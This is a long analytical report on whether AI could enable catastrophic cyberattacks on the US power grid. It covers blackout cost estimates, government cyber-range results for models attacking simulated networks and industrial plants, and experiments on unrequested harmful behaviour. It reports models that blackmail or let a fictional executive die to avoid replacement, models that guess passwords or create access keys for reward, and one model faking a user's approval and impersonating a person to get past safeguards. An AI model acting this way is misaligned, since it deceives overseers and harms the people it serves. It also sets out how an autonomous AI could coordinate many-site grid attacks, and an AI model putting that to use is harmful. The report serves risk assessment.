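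No attacker has yet breached the US grid on a large scale, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). A senior US energy official told McDonnell that the threat is growing, partly because the grid is expanding to power AI, which gives attackers more targets.

### How far a failure can spread without an attacker

Accidents have caused much bigger blackouts than hackers have. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to about 55 million people, lost power in what ENTSO-E describes as a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting generators. Roughly a hundred times as many people were affected as in the 2015 attack in Ukraine. But Portugal's grid operator restored its high-voltage network soon after midnight, and Spain's did the same at about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the failure.

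The size of this cascade suggests that an attacker could cause widespread disruption by setting one off, but the quick recovery suggests that the disruption might not last. In this case, most equipment survived intact and nobody was trying to stop engineers from switching it back on.

It can also be hard to find out what started a blackout. ENTSO-E's final report, from March 2026, lacks key data from some of the power plants involved, so investigators had to estimate the trigger. In Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, an expert argues that if an accident leaves so little evidence, a deliberate attack could be practically invisible. The case of the Polish plant that blamed its contractor supports this. A few attacks may be missing from the record because people mistook them for accidents, although a large blackout attracts far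 more investigation than a stopped turbine.

### What $100 billion of damage would take

In July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe of the research organisation GovAI published *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper about the misuse of AI. It sets the threshold for a catastrophic attack at $100 billion of economic damage. To do that much damage, an attacker would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. GovAI describes this as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

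Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)* gives a slightly higher figure of 230,000 customers. If all of them were without power for six hours, the total loss was 230,000 × 6/24 = 57,500 customer-days of electricity. GovAI's scenario comes to 100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days, about 12,000 times as much.

A household counts as one customer, though, and the United States has roughly two people for every electricity customer. If that also holds for Ukraine, the 2015 attack caused 115,000 person-days of outage and the ratio is about 6,000, which still rounds to four orders of magnitude.

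| Event or scenario | Person-days without power | Multiple of Ukraine 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 115,000 | 1 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | At most 36 million | About 300 |
| Attack doing $10 billion of damage | About 70 million | About 600 |
| Attack doing $100 billion of damage | About 700 million | About 6,000 |

The Iberian figure is too high because it assumes that everyone was without power until the high-voltage network was fully restored. The $10 billion row takes a tenth of GovAI's larger scenario, though a long blackout probably costs more per day than a short one because backup generators run out of fuel and food spoils.

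GovAI's dollar figure also looks reasonable, at about $143 per person per day. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* cites a report by Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group, in which an attack that cuts off 100,000 customers costs nearly $39 million a day. That is $390 per customer per day, or about $195 per person. At this rate, GovAI's blackout would cost around $137 billion.

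GovAI considers two ways to keep so many people without power for a week. The first is to physically damage critical equipment. Large transformers can take months to make and are often built to order, so if enough of them failed, operators couldn't restore power just by switching equipment back on. But destroying equipment is much harder than turning it off. In a 2007 US government test, engineers wrecked a generator with digital commands alone, but they had turned off its protective devices beforehand. Specialists still disagree about whether an attacker could do the same to a generator in normal use.

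The second way is to trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. The attacker would have to keep interfering while engineers restart the grid, disconnect suspicious computers and send people to work the switches by hand. Bahrami and colleagues' suggestion to compare the speed of an attack with the speed of recovery fits this case well. In Ukraine and Poland, recovery was faster. To sustain a blackout for a week, an attacker would have to repeatedly outpace engineers who now know they are under attack.

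GovAI found no single technical skill whose absence keeps today's attackers from causing such a blackout. The main obstacle appears to be coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. AI companies often test their models for one dangerous skill at a time. Doing well on one of these tests doesn't mean a model would make much difference to an attacker, and a model that does badly could still help a well-staffed team with the coordination.

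The attackers in the Polish case hit dozens of small targets without causing a cascade or destroying any generators, so the number of sites is not a good measure by itself. Some analysts think hitting a few well-chosen targets would be enough to start a huge blackout. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) mentions a scenario in which losing just nine transformers could cause widespread outages in the United States. If that is right, starting a huge blackout might take far fewer attacks than GovAI's range suggests, though the attacker would still have to keep it going for a week.

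GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures aimed only at this threat. An AI system that could help fairly unskilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably already pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out without AI, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside wartime, so it is unclear how much making one easier would change.

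GovAI describes attacks that do $10 billion of damage as looking "qualitatively easier", and $10 billion might be a more useful threshold. The table suggests that the Iberian accident caused up to half as many person-days without power as a $10 billion attack would, even though it did no large-scale lasting damage and nobody was trying to prolong it. The 2003 blackout in North America, which affected about 50 million people, cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. An attacker might therefore reach $10 billion with one well-timed cascade of outages, but would also have to stop the grid from recovering to reach $100 billion.

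### Other estimates, larger and smaller

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, studied a similar attack. In its scenario, hackers take 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States offline. According to Insurance Journal, this leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington D.C. without power, costs the US economy $243 billion and leads to $21.4 billion in insurance claims. In the most extreme version, the hackers take out twice as many generators and the cost exceeds $1 trillion.

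The Lloyd's scenario thus cuts power to about as many people as GovAI's but causes more than twice the damage. Fortune (2015) puts the blackout at about four days, which works out to around $650 per person per day, over four times GovAI's figure. Part of the gap arises because Lloyd's includes effects on the wider economy for years afterwards. Power Magazine also notes that places such as New York City would have intermittent blackouts for weeks after power was first restored. The scenario depends on generators catching fire and breaking apart, a kind of damage specialists disagree about, and Lloyd's considers the disaster a remote possibility. The study is therefore more useful for estimating what a large blackout could cost than for judging what hackers can do.

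*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) considers much smaller attacks. It presents nine models of how people might use AI in cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers by how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. Two of the models concern power grids. In one, attackers black out a utility with 500,000 customers. In the other, a state cuts off 3 to 5 gigawatts of supply to about a million customers, and keeps the attack small enough to avoid retaliation.

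Even in the larger of these, only about four times as many customers lose power as in Ukraine in 2015. GovAI's 100 million people correspond to about 50 million customers, which is 50 times the number in the larger one. It makes sense that a model of likely attacks would include only relatively small ones, because a state that fears retaliation has good reason to limit the damage it does.

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase, which suggests that AI helps attackers both try more often and succeed more often. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the inputs for one risk model, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about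 the probability of success. AI systems have also become much more capable since late 2025.

### Which limits would apply to an AI system

All of these studies assume a human attacker who uses AI, if at all, as a tool. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in which Stix and colleagues grade losses of control, contains one of the few attempts to estimate the cost of infrastructure disruption by an AI system itself. For a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out, they asked what Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States. The comparison covers the closure of ports, hospitals and power lines, but it probably overstates the cost of locked computers because hurricanes also flood homes and knock down buildings. It also doesn't explain how an AI system would manage to lock administrators out, and the limits on human attackers are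 the best starting point for that question.

GovAI considers the capacity to coordinate many attacks the most important limit, but it is also the limit that an AI system might escape most easily. Bahrami and colleagues describe a "human ceiling" on cyber operations, because analysts can study only so many targets and a team can run only so many campaigns at once. The attackers spent 11 days preparing at the smaller Polish plant. At that pace, one team would need three years to prepare attacks on a hundred sites one after another. A hundred copies of an AI agent could work on all of them at once and immediately share anything they learned.

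An attacker that can attack more targets than it needs can also tolerate some failures. Suppose it needs to disable 45 substations at the same time and has an 80% chance of disabling each one it tries. If it can try only 50, it succeeds about 5% of the time. If it can try 70, it almost always succeeds. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

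The copies would need a lot of computing power. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the cost of running advanced models is becoming a serious constraint in cyber operations, but that it will hurt defenders more, because they have to protect everything while an attacker can pick a few targets. This constraint would be tighter for an AI system acting against its developer's wishes than for a government, because the system would have to take computing power without anyone noticing, while a government can pay for it.

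An agent would still have to get into each utility's network, and these networks have different equipment and different configuration mistakes. Copying the agent doesn't make any particular network easier to enter, although the reused passwords in Poland show that the same credentials can sometimes give access to many sites. A computer worm, which spreads by itself, could also reach many networks. GovAI covers that threat in a separate report.

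Working on many sites also makes discovery more likely. If each of a hundred sites has just a 2% chance of detecting an intruder, and these chances are independent, the chance that none of them does is only 13%. A utility that found an intruder could then warn the others. But discovery doesn't guarantee that anyone stops the attack. At the large Polish plant, security software had detected a probable password theft months before the attack, and intruders still managed to return.

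The hardest obstacle for an attacker is probably learning how each site works. The attackers in Ukraine needed months to understand the control networks of a few companies, and those in Poland failed where their reconnaissance was incomplete. Some of what an attacker needs to know isn't on any computer, such as which switches a crew can work by hand and how quickly it can reach them. A state can recruit a former employee, or buy the same controller and practise on it. The attackers in Poland had a version of one controller's software that none of the affected sites used, so they probably got it elsewhere, perhaps for practice. An AI system without people to help it or hardware to practise on would find this much harder, although it might learn a lot from manuals and stolen documents. Tests can partly measure how much AI models can already do with industrial equipment.

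Working faster may not help much with this. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation usually loses some of the other two. They think AI could weaken this trade-off. But an AI agent that rushes through an unfamiliar control network is also more likely to set off an alarm or stop the wrong machine.

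If AI removes attackers' staffing limits but they still need access and site knowledge, the danger should grow most where sites are alike and poorly protected, as the Polish wind farms were. That suggests widespread but fairly short disruptions. The $10 billion blackout would become more plausible sooner than the $100 billion one, because the attacker wouldn't have to destroy large transformers or keep crews from restoring power for a week.

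Fear of retaliation is the other limit that might not apply to an AI system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorist groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. An AI system has no territory to bomb. It can still lose its hardware, but that threat would do little to deter a system that is about to be replaced anyway, or one that causes a blackout as a side effect. The state in Murray and colleagues' model keeps its attack small to avoid a response. Such AI systems would not have that reason to stop at a million customers.

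A government that suffers a blackout may also retaliate against the wrong country, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn could happen after a stealthy attack. Analysts still disagree about which group attacked Poland, even though they could examine the attackers' tools. If an AI system blacked out a region during an international crisis, the government there would probably suspect its rival first. The damage could then include a war, which the estimates based on days without power all leave out.

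## How AI models perform in tests against industrial systems

The hackers in Ukraine and Poland had to learn how each site worked before they could disrupt it, and an AI system acting alone would have to do the same. Several organisations have had AI models attack simulated networks, and a few have connected the models to industrial equipment. In all these tests a person told the model to attack, so the results are evidence about capability, not about whether a model would choose to attack.

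### The British cyber ranges during 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds cyber ranges in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. One, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Another, The Last Ones, simulates an office network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network.

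Models solved The Last Ones first, although it has 32 steps and Cooling Tower has seven. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the office steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

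By May AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this jump came without a new model release. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% could plausibly have solved Cooling Tower three times. But in those three runs the model completed both the office and industrial steps, which no model had done before.

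AISI's newest result, from 1 December 2026, comes from a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research, not a power company as the name suggests, and the model has to gain administrator control of the research computers. AISI spent five months building it and left out the deliberate weak path that its earlier ranges had. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

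| Range | Model | Results published in 2026 | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (weakly defended office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 |
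| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This matters for infrastructure because operational technology is often old or proprietary, and a model that could only run existing hacking tools would soon get stuck.

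Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network in several ways. It had automatic security software but nobody watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a shorter route to the protected computers than AISI had intended.

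AISI also switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking. How much this matters depends on the threat. A criminal using the public version of a model would have to get around those safeguards. If the model itself had the harmful goal, training it to refuse hacking requests might not help, because nobody would be asking it to hack. A separate filter that reads the model's output could still block the attack, but only if the model was running on its developer's computers.

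Zero Energy contains no operational technology (OT), but it is still relevant to the industrial case. In April, the office part of Cooling Tower stopped the models. A model that can take over a hardened office network would probably get through that part more often. Its overall score would then depend on the industrial steps, and we can learn little about those from three successful runs.

### Model plants and real equipment

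Two other tests involved equipment closer to what a utility uses. In summer 2025, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They wanted to reproduce known kinds of attack quickly, so that defenders could fix a weakness and rerun the attack to check the fix. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

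The researchers had described the attack to the model in ordinary language and written some of the tools it used. When one of these tools failed during one run, Claude switched to a different known technique without being told to. That is a small sign of independence, but the experiment mostly measured how fast a model could rebuild an attack that experts had chosen. Anthropic's account gives no success rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now several generations old.

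More recently, the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised computer at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, tried other approaches when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

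This is the most direct evidence against the view that OT is too unfamiliar for AI models. It suggests that a model can quickly work out much about equipment it hasn't seen before, which the attackers at the smaller Polish plant only partly managed in 11 days. But Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. A laboratory is also much smaller than a working plant, and moving equipment falls far short of damaging it or keeping a plant shut while its staff try to restart it.

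*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude could help hackers develop strategies against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves at water utilities. These tests concern misuse by people, so they apply only partly to an AI system pursuing a harmful goal. A model acting alone would have the same technical knowledge, but nobody would correct its mistakes.

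### Planning an attack and carrying it out

In the largest industrial test by number of attempts, the security company Frenos had ten AI models plan attacks without carrying them out. Frenos gave the models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a particular objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the research included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan.

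| Models tested by Frenos | Complete attack plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos counted as frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models averaged 252 attempts each, so luck can't explain the difference between 90% and 30%. Surprisingly, three models that Frenos considered among the most capable did worse than an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The three might have been worse at planning or refused some of the tasks. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right or relate the scores to AISI's results.

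Frenos sells security products to the companies its results would alarm, which doesn't make the scores wrong but is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test. The more important limit is that a plan could succeed in this test without having to work on a real machine.

A good plan can easily fail when an attacker tries to carry it out. If a plan has seven steps, as Cooling Tower does, and each step has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 21% chance (0.8⁷). If the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, each step works 96% of the time and the whole plan about 75% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters so much whether a model can recover from its mistakes and whether anyone notices them before it does.

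*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Fudan University in China, tested execution on a larger scale. In one set of tasks, the model starts outside and tries to break into 15 real web applications containing 110 security flaws. In another, it already has a foothold and tries to spread through eight simulated company networks containing 156 computers. Some of these networks have defences, including decoy computers that exist only to catch intruders, but none simulates an industrial plant.

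Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the break-in tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With more specific hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The systems often missed hidden parts of an application, got different results when they repeated a task, and fell for the decoys. They also found some real flaws that nobody had known about.

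These scores suggest a much less capable attacker than the results on The Last Ones do, although GPT-5.5 was tested on both. One likely reason is that The Last Ones has an intentional route to success and no defences. However, an intruder may need only one flaw to get into a company, so the chance of a break-in could be higher than the 16.1% score. The 15 applications have about seven flaws each, and a model with an independent 16.1% chance of exploiting each of seven flaws would exploit at least one about 71% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a model that misses one flaw in an application is more likely to miss the others.

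### What a live plant has that a test leaves out

Even if all of these scores are accurate, there are reasons to doubt that an AI system could shut down a working power station. Sites differ, defenders respond, manipulating physical processes requires local knowledge, and a clumsy attacker may set off the safety systems. Some of these factors help the defender more than others.

The design of a company's network strongly affects how hard it is to attack. SANS, a security training organisation, describes incidents in which intruders moved quickly from entry to impact because the network had few internal barriers. In better-designed networks, the same kinds of intrusion were slower and easier to notice. An AI model that scores well on a weakly defended test network might therefore succeed against a small water utility but not a large grid operator. An attacker who wants any disruption at all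 can choose the weakest site, but one trying to black out a particular region has to deal with whatever equipment that region has.

The biggest gap in AISI's ranges is that they have no human defenders. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can try one approach after another until something works. At a real company, one of those attempts might lead someone to disconnect the model. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, which would give a good security team plenty of time to find the intrusion.

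Many industrial sites don't have such a team. Fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which describes findings by the OT security company Dragos. About 30% of the incidents that Dragos investigated in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. A range without defenders is thus unrealistic for a well-protected company but fairly realistic for the OT at many others. Staff at those sites would still notice if a pump stopped, but by then the attacker would have succeeded at least briefly.

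A stronger objection is that attackers may lack local knowledge of the plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses the view that intruders often reach industrial computers without understanding the process well enough to do much harm. The simulated plants that models have attacked are a poor test of whether models could gain this understanding, because they have a few pieces of equipment and a clear objective, whereas a real plant has years of repairs and workarounds.

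The security company Kaspersky expects this protection to weaken. Industrial firms increasingly ask public AI models for help with OT problems, and Kaspersky thinks attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up in those models. This seems more plausible for knowledge that applies to many sites, such as how a common type of pump behaves, than for the quirks of a single plant.

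In a real campaign against Mexican government bodies, including a water and drainage utility, hackers used Claude for most of the technical work. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that Claude picked out an interface to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target and helped develop a route towards it. The attackers never got in, and Dragos found no evidence that they reached any control systems. An AI model could therefore recognise industrial systems on a network it had not seen before, but its help was not enough to get the attackers into them. Newer models might do better, and the hackers might have succeeded with more time.

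Safety systems limit the damage an attacker can do, but they don't necessarily keep the plant running. If protective equipment stops a turbine in time, the turbine is undamaged but produces no electricity. Losing one plant is a minor problem for the grid, but if many stopped at once, the safety systems could help spread the failure, as the relays did in 2003. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect fewer burnt-out transformers, but it is weaker evidence that there would be fewer blackouts.

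### Why the scores may be too low

Most published scores are for models that better ones have since replaced. To track the pace of improvement, AISI estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

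The exact rate is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and some of the human times are estimates. But other tests also show fast progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test on real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, which human experts consider very hard.

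None of these trends comes from industrial tasks. The few public results for OT come from different organisations using different methods, and Cooling Tower is the only test here that AISI gave to successive versions of a model. The rise from no successes to three in ten attempts is real progress, but there are too few results to fit a reliable curve. It is reasonable to expect industrial scores to rise with general hacking skill, since the early failures on Cooling Tower came from its office part. They might then level off where the work depends on physical knowledge that models can't get from a network.

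Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are improving as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that they trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

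If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy might appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps. Such a model would matter for loss of control as well as for crime, because a developer can monitor or withdraw a closed model but not downloaded copies of an open-weight one. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the test.

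Many tests also use simple software to run the model, which can hold its score down. AISI limits how much text a model can process in its shorter tasks so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better setup could have given the models "more of an edge". Hints from Liu and colleagues roughly doubled one of GPT-5.5's scores, which suggests that the model often had the skill to exploit a flaw but didn't know where to look.

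An AI system acting on its own would not get hints or improvements to its software unless it had learned to produce them itself. It would also have to find a target and get into the network, whereas the test ranges provide a target and network access. Some features of these tests make the scores too low as estimates of what an AI system pursuing a harmful goal could do, and others make them too high. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

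Poor test results aren't entirely reassuring either, because even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt a service. Sabin reports that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. An attempt that would be recorded as a failure on a test range might leave a real water utility's customers without supply for an afternoon. This is most relevant to the AI systems with poor judgement that Taylor worries about. But an accidental stoppage at one site would usually be short and would alert the staff.

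All of the tests so far involve one target at a time, but GovAI considers coordinating attacks on many targets the main obstacle to a catastrophic blackout. Computing costs might not be much of a barrier, since taking over a hundred networks like Zero Energy at $168 each would cost about $17,000. A test of coordination would need several different kinds of plants on one simulated grid, with human operators trying to keep the power on.

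## What experiments show about models choosing to cause harm

The harmful-goal condition concerns harm that nobody asked for, but in the tests against industrial systems, a person told the model to attack. To study unrequested harm, researchers invent situations in which a harmful action would help a model keep running or reach its goal, and count how often the model takes that action.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

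The best-known of these experiments came from Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic in June 2025. They gave a model access to the emails of a fictitious company that planned to replace it or had goals that conflicted with its own. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of AI agents, the model in many cases defended its original goal against the company and its possible replacement, sometimes by blackmail. Researchers call this behaviour "agentic misalignment".

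According to Fortune (2025), leading models from different developers would normally refuse harmful requests, but sometimes blackmailed people or helped with corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals ethically. The researchers took the similarity between developers' models as a sign of a basic risk in AI agents rather than a quirk of one company's training.

In the most extreme scenario, the company's chief technology officer was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature. According to *I must delete the evidence*, the agent often chose an action that would have led to the officer's death. Lynch and colleagues themselves called this scenario "highly improbable".

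Critics object that the scenarios are contrived, and Anthropic largely concedes this. According to Fortune, the company stressed that the tests limited the model's choices to force it to act in certain ways. In the comparison p × S + (1 − p) × F > B, the designers had pushed B, the value of cooperating, close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that some models act roughly as the theory predicts when cooperation gets them almost nothing. It does not measure how often a real agent would be in that position. At a real company, an agent could usually object, ask another manager or settle for reaching part of its goal.

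Contrived tests can still be useful, just as it is useful to crash cars into walls at angles few drivers will ever meet. But a crash test uses the same physics as a real crash, and it is less clear that a model behaves the same way in an invented story as it would in real use.

### Was it only playing a part?

Anthropic's explanation gives some support to the view that the models were playing a role. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, a German news report from May 2026, the company believes the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. On this account, the model was trained on many stories about threatened AI systems and, when it was placed in a similar story, continued it in the usual way. This resembles the persona selection Taylor describes.

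If the blackmail was role-play, it is weak evidence of a lasting goal. A model that plays a villain in one conversation may have no such aim in the next, so it would be unlikely to spend months preparing an attack on a grid. This is less reassuring about short disruptions, because an agent with access to real switches could cut off customers with a few commands while still playing the role.

If role-play explains the harmful behaviour, training the model to play a better character might reduce it. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced its rate of agentic misalignment to zero. This surprised the company because the chats involved no tools or autonomous work, whereas in the test the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it. The improvement from such different chats suggests that the model did not just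 memorise how to pass the test.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that none blackmails anyone during the test. According to heise, the problem is now considered solved.

That conclusion is uncertain because Haiku 4.5 often remarked during testing that it seemed to be in a test. Willison (2025) quotes the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic had tested it on three families of scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, and the model made such remarks in all three. Anthropic therefore chose not to publish the full results, because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. The perfect scores could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or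 both.

An outside replication in June 2026 had a similar problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a way of prompting models to reason about ethics and tests whether it reduces harmful actions in two of the 2025 scenarios. Every model refused to send confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or hedged, and many of the hedges were refusals cut off by the length limit. There was too little bad behaviour for the experiment to measure whether the prompting helped.

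*Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. That seems right, because developers have had the 2025 scenarios for well over a year, and descriptions of them may be in models' training data. The high blackmail rates from 2025 no longer describe current models, but the low rates from 2026 are poor evidence of how a model would behave in a situation that no developer has trained for.

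### Bad habits that spread

The blackmail scenarios put pressure on a model that its developer had trained to behave well. Other experiments have tested what happens when the training itself goes wrong. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area led it to give harmful answers to questions on quite different subjects.

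In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. The same training damages a model's answers to some questions much more than to others. They also tested whether changing the learning schedule, which controls how strongly each example alters the model, would let it learn the narrow task just as well without becoming worse elsewhere. They found no strong example of this, although they tried only one narrow task.

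They also looked at activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Using activations recorded before the narrow training, they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The training also shifted the activations for its own examples and for the unrelated test questions in fairly similar directions. This suggests that what the model learned from the narrow training is not stored separately from everything else. Training a model to do one bad thing seems to shift many of its other answers in a similar direction, and its earlier tendencies influence which answers become most misaligned.

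A company could accidentally cause broad misalignment in a model that controls infrastructure. For example, a firm that adapts a model to run pumps might train it on years of operators' records, including times when operators skipped safety checks to save time. Nobody has shown that such records would have this effect, and most of them would presumably be harmless. But the firm could not assume that a bad habit would stay within the task where the model learned it.

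A milder version of this has already happened in the ordinary training of a leading model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes training tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen. A few began with a login page but supplied no password. The model could earn a reward by guessing a common one, and in more extreme cases it created new access keys to get past the page.

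Anthropic then built a test from computer environments that did not have this flaw in training. All the Claude models it tested tried to guess the login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tried something more serious in about 20% of runs. When the company audited its computer-use training, it found that around half of the environments either rewarded such shortcuts or made them easy to take. It removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

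This is narrower than emergent misalignment, because the habit spread to similar tasks but did not make the model hostile to people in general. The habit matters for infrastructure. The attackers in Poland got into many sites where the equipment still had its factory passwords, and a model that guesses passwords whenever it reaches a login page could enter such a site while doing an ordinary task.

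### What current models do

Anthropic has one model investigate another to look for behaviour that nobody thought to test individually. In the September 2026 audit, the investigator ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. It could write the instructions, play the user, invent tools and start again if a line of questioning produced nothing useful. A third model scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than the earlier Mythos 5.

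The scores are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that they are hard to interpret in absolute terms because they depend on which scenarios the company chose. It also says the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and only approximates situations in which many AI agents work together. Both limitations matter for infrastructure, where an agent might run for months alongside others.

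Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of the model, which provides evidence from real use rather than invented scenarios. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the model worked around a restriction. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model passed it by making up a quotation from the user. In another, a second AI agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from a person, so the model started a new agent and pretended to be that person. An automatic safeguard blocked the attempt.

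Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. The company's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term deception. Both points count against the scenario in which an AI system secretly plans a blackout for its own reasons.

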